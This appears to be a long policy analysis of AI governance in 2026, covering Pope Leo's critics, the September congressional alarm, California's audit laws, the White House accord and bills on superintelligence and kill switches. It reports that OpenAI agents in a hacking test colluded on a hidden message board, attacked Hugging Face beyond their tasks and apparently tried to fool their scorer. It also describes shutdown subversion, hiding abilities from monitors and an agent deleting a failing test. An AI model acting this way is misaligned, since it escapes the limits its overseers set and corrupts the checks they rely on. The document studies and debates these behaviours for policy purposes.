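The loudest critics are investors. In November 2025, before the encyclical, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted, and later deleted, a meme mocking Leo's call for technologists to build with moral discernment. In June 2026 Peter Thiel, co-founder of the data company Palantir, said that Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists". Both accounts come from Letters from Leo, which is not neutral about either investor.

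Thiel's remark is an insult, but it is close to a serious argument that if democracies restrain their developers and China does not, the restraint will only change who leads. Leo answers that people who see AI as a race focus on winning and forget whoever they leave behind. That is a fair moral point, but it does not settle what a government should do if its rival keeps racing. His call for international institutions is the better reply, because a rule that binds both sides removes much of the fear of losing.

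The charge of hostility to technology is weak. Leo says in paragraph 4 that technology is not humanity's enemy, and he said in the speech Andreessen mocked that innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation. A more careful critic could say that Leo gives too little weight to the harm caused by delay. He wants everyone to have access to new medical treatments, but somebody has to develop them first, and a slower pace would hurt people who are ill now.

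Vagueness is the more serious problem. AP's *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* reports that Leo considers it most urgent to find institutions that can put known principles into practice. He asks for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", which almost any government could endorse, including China's. He does not say who would inspect a laboratory, or what would happen to a country that refused. This is partly excusable, since Leo writes in the encyclical that the Church claims no final opinion on many concrete questions and leaves the debate to experts. His most specific demand is a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he urged on the governments due to meet in Geneva that November. Diplomats could turn this demand into a treaty article, though they would still have to agree on what counts as autonomous.

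## The alarm in Washington in September 2026

Many members of the US Congress suddenly began calling for institutions for AI about seven weeks before Pope Leo did the same in an October speech. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and the company's chief executive then called for slower progress. Unlike the signatories of the 2023 letters, those who raised the alarm in 2026 could point to something that had already happened. The alarm lasted most of September, but the White House responded only with a voluntary agreement that carried no penalties.

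### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, two from the evaluation nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research. The researchers published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

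OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack, although they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. At first they had seemed to be stealing answers, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described it that way. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test. These agents had found a way to produce the right answers anyway, but expected the scorer to check their method. OpenAI had apparently never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking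 anyone.

This motive is more worrying than theft because an agent trying to fool its examiner has a reason to interfere with oversight, whereas one seeking only answers can stop once it has them. Even so, this was not a loss of control in the strict sense, since the attack wound down within days as many of the agents' runs ended. It was closer to Wiener's bottle factory, because OpenAI could have switched the agents off but did not know that it needed to. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, agents had been hacking through various systems, including some of OpenAI's own, for two months before anyone realised.

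The agents also gave themselves names and told one another apart, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes a METR employee who called them a "complex mini-society of AIs". This behavior shows self-awareness only in the narrow sense and is not evidence that the agents felt anything. The politicians who reacted in September talked about control and hardly mentioned machine minds.

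The investigation had serious limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which restricted them to the period around the attack and could remove non-public information from their report. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what they flagged. They also had to use AI models, including one that had taken part in the attack, to read some 1,300 very long transcripts. Wijk told The Indian Express that this analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The conclusions about motive are therefore less certain than the fact of the attack, which OpenAI admitted.

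There were other incidents. METR had documented 44 cases by May in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic later reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Meta also disclosed an incident.

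### Coxon and Amodei

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* quotes his accusation that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. He added that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

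Two researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come in the next few years. Coxon's post described what people in the laboratories believe but contained no new measurements, and his colleagues' replies made his description much more credible. The posts are good evidence of opinion at Anthropic but weak evidence of how large the danger is, because there are no past extinctions by AI against which to check a figure like Hubinger's.

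Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which Amodei conceded had hurt nobody and done minimal economic damage. He worried, however, that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

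Amodei's plan had three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He wrote that parts of the second were legally difficult and needed government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

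Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore had an answer to what anyone would do with the time, which the 2023 letter had explained badly. But he did not propose to halt training and wrote that progress would "still seem fast", so it is hard to say what would count as breaking the promise.

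OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei the same day and promised evaluators similar access (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold (The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*).

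### Congress and the race with China

Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action within three days of Coxon's post. Their proposals differed widely. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, while Representative Ted Lieu was promoting a bipartisan bill for a "kill switch". Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing.

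Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, thought Amodei had not gone "nearly far enough". He wanted companies to face liability or criminal penalties when their AI breaks the law, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI*. He also asked why Anthropic did not simply support a ban on self-improving AI if that was what worried its chief executive.

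Some Republicans were alarmed too. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Senator Ted Cruz said on television, "This is scary stuff", but he had also shared posts questioning whether Coxon was working with nonprofits that fund liberal causes and warn about AI, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

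One senior Democratic committee member told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The member supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would save their staff from having to learn about the subject.

House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed an emergency session. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* quotes his warning on 13 September that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted lawmakers to meet AI executives instead and said he had raised the idea with President Trump. The next day Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

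Johnson's argument has some force against a slowdown that binds only American companies, and Amodei evidently recognized this, since his third step depends on foreign governments. The argument is much weaker against a duty to report break-ins or keep a working off switch, which would take developers little time. China was also setting standards for its own developers. Version 3.0 of its voluntary safety framework appeared on the day of Trump's post, and officials were already drafting a mandatory standard for agents.

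Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump was unenthusiastic about going further. He said America was ahead and asked, "Why would I want to do anything?"

### Why this warning worked

Other insiders had raised similar concerns shortly before. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier, saying companies were "underinvesting in safety". In late July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, had petitioned the government to help slow automated AI development. In June, Amodei had called for mandatory tests for loss of control. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* described a broader response to Coxon than to earlier statements by company staff, including from lawmakers who rarely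 argued about AI.

The Hugging Face attack was probably the most important reason for the alarm. In 2023 Altman could only tell senators that a model might one day copy itself out of a laboratory, and sceptics could call that science fiction. By September 2026 OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had attacked another company, which made Coxon's warning believable. But the attack did not cause the alarm by itself. Lawmakers had known about it since July and had responded with a House bill on security audits and some letters to OpenAI, but with much less alarm than in September.

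Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity, which made it hard to accuse him of trying to raise its value. But personal sacrifice cannot fully explain the alarm, because Geoffrey Hinton had left a senior job at Google in 2023 to speak freely. The policy adviser Sam Silverman told the *Wall Street Journal* that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. That is an exaggeration, since researchers had been signing letters and testifying for years. But current employees at a leading laboratory agreed, by name and within hours, that their own work might kill everyone. That may have been new, and a politician could repeat it in one sentence.

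The election best explains the timing. Members of Congress were eight weeks from the 3 November midterms, and opposition to data centres had already made AI a local issue in both parties. Lieu blamed the Trump administration for letting the industry "run wild" and added, "November is coming." Former President Obama urged Democrats to put AI oversight at the centre of their agenda. Electoral advantage is a less convincing explanation for Hawley and Cruz, who were not on the ballot that year.

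The election also made a law less likely. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess, and many Democrats were already calling AI a task for 2027, when they hoped to control at least one chamber. In John Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and a favourable mood, but members could not agree on a proposal. The most promising Senate effort, a bill that Democrat Amy Klobuchar was drafting with senior Republicans, had no public text yet.

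### California's audit law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside audits of AI on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. The legislative history in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the state Senate had given the first of them its final approval on 30 August, by 37 votes to none, so that law was not written in response to the post.

Senate Bill 813 requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits compliance with state AI law must be registered, and auditors may not review their own earlier work.

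Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor. Section 8898.4 of Senate Bill 813 says so explicitly, although the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests the opposite. The main incentive to hire one is that a court may consider an audit if someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, though the audit does not settle the case. That might persuade a careful developer to pay for an audit, but reckless developers, whose models most need checking, can go without one.

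The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected even to this, arguing that California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. In 2024 it had opposed a stricter California bill, vetoed by Newsom, that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models.

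Newsom's real response to the alarm was an executive order on 18 September that brought forward several of the deadlines to 2027. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), the order also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on placing auditors inside AI companies, a government-verified kill switch, and mandatory reporting of loss-of-control events. Those measures would be much closer to what Amodei and Lieu were asking for, but the order only commissioned advice on them.

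### The White House accord

Johnson met the executives at the White House on 29 September. Trump signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with six industry leaders: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The document had one page of text and one page of signatures. The accord followed a voluntary scheme from August for government review of new models, whose terms the administration had kept private, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

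Under the accord, each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. One passage, plainly a reference to the summer's incidents, says that companies should ensure their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.

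Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) observed in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that some of the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

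| | Amodei's essay | California's two laws | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Evaluators with employee-like access | Registered auditors, if a developer hires them | An outside auditor, plus company staff and directors |
| Who has to comply | Anthropic, by its own promise | Auditors | Nobody, legally |
| Limit on the pace of AI progress | Yes, if companies and governments agree | No | No |

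Amodei signed the accord although it omits what he called for in his title. Afterwards he said the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Musk described the arrangement as "grading each other's homework", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), and thought this better than companies grading only their own. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, called for liability and regulation instead, because the public suffers the consequences when companies race.

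An outside audit could still help. If an auditor had looked at OpenAI's test environment in June and known what to look for, the company might have learned what its agents were doing before the agents reached Hugging Face. But a company can choose a friendly auditor or ignore a critical one, and the accord gives the government no way to find out.

That same day Trump promised never to "stifle" a technology that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". Wiener had used the same comparison to warn that workers would need protection, but Trump treated the size of the change as a reason to leave developers alone. He also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The new term would cover even a government chatbot that helps with passport forms, which is likely to make it harder to debate a ban on actual superintelligence.

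### Is talk of danger advertising?

Townhall (2026), a conservative opinion site, argued that Sanders had fallen for the companies' marketing. It reasoned that a technology that could end civilisation must also be powerful enough to transform a customer's business, so the warnings advertise the product. It said Vice President JD Vance, Nvidia's Huang, Hugging Face's chief executive Clem Delangue and the columnist Parmy Olson shared this view. A related suspicion is that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its lead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted both accusations in June.

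Several facts support the sceptics. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, and one of his two reasons for slowing down was an embarrassing failure at his main competitor. Under his proposal, Anthropic could keep training models. Large companies can also afford auditors more easily than start-ups can.

The theory that fear is good advertising does not fit Coxon well, since he gave up his shares and accused both companies of recklessness. Huang and Zuckerberg sell chips and AI, so they would presumably use fear too if it attracted customers, but they have played down the fear of runaway systems. The attack on Hugging Face led to a Senate investigation of OpenAI and hostile letters to the company from both parties. On 28 September OpenAI held back a model, Astra 6.1, because it had failed internal safety tests, an expensive decision that is hard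 to explain as marketing.

Anthropic's share prospectus also warned of existential risks to humanity, the *Financial Times* reported. Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus because investors can sue over omitted risks. The warning is therefore probably not a boast or a confession, and it is weaker evidence for either side than it looks.

Townhall wrongly describes AI as massively complex "if-then" trees. It also claimed that today's systems are not autonomous agents, after hundreds of agents had attacked a company nobody told them to attack. The marketing theory does not depend on those mistakes. But as with the warnings of 2023, a self-interested claim can still be true, so it makes sense to look for evidence that does not come from the company. That is one reason METR's short and restricted visit mattered so much.

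Taylor Budowich, who runs a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, offered a different explanation, calling the demands for regulation "naked political activism". Critics of the September warnings sometimes argued both that talk of extinction sells AI and that it is political activism. These arguments conflict, because if such talk sells AI, the activists who spread it are helping the industry.

### From the election to December

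Voters gave their clearest verdict on AI in the November elections through local ballot measures on data centres. CNBC counted 41 of these measures in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and pollution, so the results show that AI had become a political liability in many towns, but not that voters feared losing control of it.

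On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, they relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited the company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity. Under the main such law, private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property, which is hard to do when the catastrophe they fear has not happened.

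Four days later California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This case is more conventional because it concerns who is responsible for something that has already happened, a question similar to the one Mady Delvaux raised about robots in 2016. Reporting such incidents was still largely voluntary, so the suit may also make companies less willing to do it. Wijk and colleagues had worried that a harsh response would discourage companies from inviting investigators in. A legal duty to report would reduce that problem, because companies would then also face a penalty for staying silent.

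Congress had not created a general duty of that kind. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their ban on superintelligence in September, and in November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". The superintelligence ban had not become law by then, and apparently neither had any of the milder bills that members promoted in September.

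## American bills to keep AI under human control

In September 2026, members of Congress could choose between several AI bills, which differ mostly in the danger they address. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the most capable AI outright. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let companies build it if they can switch it off. Representative Ro Khanna is mainly concerned about AI that improves itself, while Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the government to test models before release. All the sponsors had to describe the danger precisely enough for a court to recognise it, which proved difficult.

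### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, which the sponsors define by both general ability and the power to do harm.

Sanders and Casar narrowed the first definition between the announcement and a later press release. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary issued with the announcement, covers any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Neither summary specifies which humans the AI is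 compared with, though a model might beat the average adult at most written exams and still lose to a specialist in every subject.

The second definition covers AI with the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Because the definition depends on ability, a prosecutor would not have to prove that the system had any desires. But nobody can test that ability directly, so the evidence would have to come from tests of lesser abilities and from expert opinion.

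The bill goes much further by also banning systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". It lists six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of them, even for use inside a company.

The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying an AI's own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors singled out as dangerous in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

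The sponsors' announcements mention neither self-awareness nor consciousness. The closest they come is the idea of a system modifying its own functions. A system probably needs some representation of itself to do this deliberately, but a program can rewrite its own code without feeling anything. The federal bill can work without anyone settling whether AI is self-aware, whereas the Ohio bill declares that no AI is.

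### The pause, the department and the penalties

The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a piece of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or about 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup>, operations, so the pause would cover it. The same model trained on 16 trillion tokens would be about as capable but fall just below the threshold.

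The threshold's main advantage is that it is easy to measure, but it is low by current standards. GPT-4, released in 2023, was at about twice that level, according to outside estimates. The pause would therefore stop nearly every new model from the leading laboratories.

The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This condition avoids Sam Altman's objection to the six-month pause proposed in 2023, but the pause could last for years because a new regulator can take that long to start working. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and it had no Senate-confirmed director until 2013. A president who disliked the AI department could also prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty.

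Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. The department would monitor systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to that for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Unlike someone building a nuclear weapon, however, an AI developer may not know what a model can do until after training it. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution and the loss of their charter, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

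### Would the bill outlaw a model already in use?

OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders and Casar announced the ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work.

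If Brockman was right, Astra would arguably have met the first version of the definition, because it would match human performance. It would not necessarily meet the later version, which requires a system to outperform humans in most domains. It would also probably fall outside the second definition, since nobody has shown that Astra could overthrow a government.

| Characteristic | Does Astra have it? |
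|---|---|
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | Very probably, since the sponsors say that current models already automate such research |
| Hacking into computers | Probably, since OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July |
| Helping to design weapons of mass destruction | It depends on how much help counts, and on whether a court considers the model with or without its safeguards |
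| Deceiving humans | On a literal reading yes, since any good language model can write a convincing lie on request |
| Modifying its own functions | It depends on whether writing itself a new software tool is enough |
| Subverting shutdown commands (probably the sixth) | It would take a test to find out |

One trait is enough, so OpenAI would probably be breaking the law by keeping Astra. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a trait counts only if it could lead to superintelligence, which might exclude ordinary lying. That argument would not work for the first trait, because AI that does AI research is the best-known route to superintelligence.

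Schlangen therefore seems right that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. He also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A developer could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk here, because the sponsors announced in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI".

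Casar, one of the bill's sponsors, told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The pause would still apply to any model with a listed trait. He also said that the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", including AI that replaces humans in developing new AI. On that view, the bill is meant to outlaw some current models.

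That position is consistent for someone who thinks current models are already too dangerous, but it makes the bill's name misleading, since most voters would not expect a ban on superintelligence to cover software they use at work. The department could let a company keep a model after removing the forbidden ability. But AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics, so removing a model's ability to do that research would probably damage much of what customers pay for.

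Khanna supports the Sanders and Casar bill but describes it differently from its sponsors. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he said it would target AI that can train itself, "something we don't have the capability to do right now". If he is right, the self-improvement ban would restrict only future systems, whereas the sponsors' press release suggests that it would apply immediately.

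### Three other designs

The other bills rely less on deciding whether a system is superintelligent.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Human Control Over AI Act | Hawley and Blumenthal's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A serious incident outside testing | A model that improves itself or changes its own core goals, containment or shutdown controls | A plan to release a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
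| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A new federal agency | The Department of Energy |
| What a developer must do | Keep a working off switch, report incidents and obey shutdown orders | Get licences, admit auditors and buy liability insurance | Join a testing programme and hand over information |
| How officials could check | Audits, inspections and system data after an order | Auditors inside every leading laboratory | Government tests of the model |
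| Status in December 2026 | Introduced in July 2026, not passed | Announced in September 2026, not law | Introduced in September 2025, not passed |

Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that offer others a model trained with more than $100 million worth of computing and that earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous year. The revenue test exempts small firms, but also rich laboratories that have not started selling anything. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year, so it could close that gap.

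The Secretary could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model after a "covered incident". The term covers interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

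That definition is much broader than the one in this report. If a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a bug and it deletes the test that revealed the bug, the agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal, even though the programmer can restore the file in a minute. Lieu and Moran list more serious examples, such as a model getting unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), but they do not limit the definition to these. Read literally, the definition would require companies to report thousands of trivial failures, each within 15 days.

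The definition may also be too narrow. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of hacking skills, so OpenAI could claim the exemption. The government could answer that a real company was never part of the test, but the bill does not define "other structured testing". The draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind. Limiting the exemption to effects inside the test environment would solve the problem.

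A company that received a shutdown order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. It could appeal within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. That would ruin a small laboratory, but it is less than 2 percent of the 2025 revenue of Google's parent company.

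The bill is more useful than these gaps suggest, because it would make companies prepare before an emergency. Officials could require steps short of a full shutdown, such as slowing a model or moving a hospital's software to an earlier version. Lieu argues that the government lacks such options now. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export control directive that led Anthropic's two most powerful models to go offline. Lieu calls this improvising with "a blunt trade instrument". But a switch controls only the copies a company runs itself, so it would not stop a model that people had downloaded or that had copied itself elsewhere.

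Khanna's bill would put independent auditors inside every leading laboratory, reporting directly to the new agency. They could notice a forbidden experiment as it happened, which Homeland Security would struggle to do from outside. According to a summary described in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), the agency would also license both training and deployment.

Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or kill switches would face criminal penalties. The penalties would give engineers a strong reason to refuse a manager's improper order. But safety researchers often switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do without them, so the law would need an exemption for authorised tests.

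Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act puts the fewest limits on what companies may build. Developers would have to take part in government testing before releasing a model, or pay at least $1 million a day. The testers would estimate the likelihood of loss of control and other dangers, and the results would help Congress decide on permanent rules.

The senators count a system as out of control when it acts against its instructions, changes its safety constraints without authorisation or subverts oversight. A chatbot that replies in English when told to use French would meet the first condition. Lieu and Moran use a similar list but include disobedience only in high-stakes settings, such as critical infrastructure. The looser wording does less harm in the Senate bill, where it is used to guide testing and not to decide whether to shut a system down.

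### Where does self-improvement begin?

Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". In the article, law professor Jonathan Zittrain notes that people might ask each generation of AI to refine what counts as "better", so later systems could improve towards a goal that no person chose.

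AI already does part of this work, which makes legislating difficult. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* reports that AI had written more than 80 percent of the code added to one developer's code base by May 2026, and that the developer's model led 26 percent of internal research and development tasks by August. People still chose the projects and led most of the work, so this was not self-improvement in Anthropic's sense.

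A company could avoid a ban limited to fully autonomous development by having one employee approve every step. A ban on any system that greatly speeds up research, as Sanders and Casar propose, would include ordinary programming assistants. The same assistant can help a bank fix its website and help a laboratory train a new model.

A limit on the share of research done by AI would be more precise, but that share is a poor guide to speed. If AI instantly finishes 26 of a project's 100 equal tasks and people do the rest at their old pace, the project takes 74 percent of the original time, so it moves about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). It moves 10 times as fast if AI does 90 tasks, and 100 times as fast if AI does 99. Automating the last few tasks therefore adds far more speed than automating the first few.

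Real research is messier, since AI takes time and someone has to check its work. METR measured progress more directly and, according to Schlangen, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, with most of the acceleration coming from the use of AI in research. People could reasonably disagree about whether this counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

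The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act under which federal evaluators could ask developers for missing figures on how much AI-driven work they complete without human review. Before a model's release, the evaluators would also test whether it can do AI research on its own. The bill would not slow anyone down, but unreviewed work is sensible to measure because it is where people are most likely to lose track of what their systems are building. If Congress later limited such work, it would have some idea of how many companies the limit would affect.

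### Innovation, China and federal power

Gary Marcus, who told the Senate in 2023 that machines did not have self-awareness, wants an AI agency but opposes the superintelligence ban. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but rejects a permanent ban that binds only the United States. Unlike the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, the bill sets no conditions for lifting the prohibition. Congress could repeal the ban, but a company would have trouble showing that superintelligence could be safe if studying it carried a prison sentence.

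House Speaker Mike Johnson objects to regulation more generally. In Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*, he argues that Congress is less qualified than the people building AI to understand it. That is true, but Congress also lacks the expertise to design aircraft, and it created an agency whose engineers check them. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes supporters of the bill who work on AI at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some of the people Johnson defers to also want the ban.

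The objection about China is stronger against the ban than against a duty to keep an off switch, which would barely delay an American developer. A pause would start in the United States immediately, while the international agreements the bill tells the government to pursue could take years. Casar acknowledged that some in the technology industry oppose a domestic pause without such an agreement. He replied, according to Roll Call, that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for regulation, but it does not address what to do if Chinese developers continue.

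Khanna gives a better answer, arguing that self-improving AI is a bigger danger to China because China is "a much more closed society". He says this gives its leaders their own reason to agree to a ban. The September 2026 version of China's safety framework does warn about recursive self-improvement. But the Chinese government has shown no wish to slow down, and a treaty would need inspectors whom both governments trusted to enter their most secret laboratories.

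In The Blaze's *Bern notice*, Justin Haskins warns that federal officials who decide which models may exist could favour companies with political connections or promote an ideology. He would rather leave more power with the states, where a captured regulator can do less damage. He cites the losses of the Postal Service and Amtrak as evidence of federal incompetence. This evidence is weak, as he partly admits, because Congress expects both to provide services that lose money.

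Haskins concedes that 50 sets of state rules would burden companies that operate nationally. A catastrophe would also cross state borders. Political abuse is still a danger, including with the kill switch, because the president can fire the Secretary of Homeland Security and a company would have to obey an order while it appealed. Lieu and Moran's bill lets companies appeal the order to a federal appeals court and requires a report to Congress. A deadline for the court to rule would strengthen that protection, because a wrongful shutdown could ruin a company before it won its appeal.

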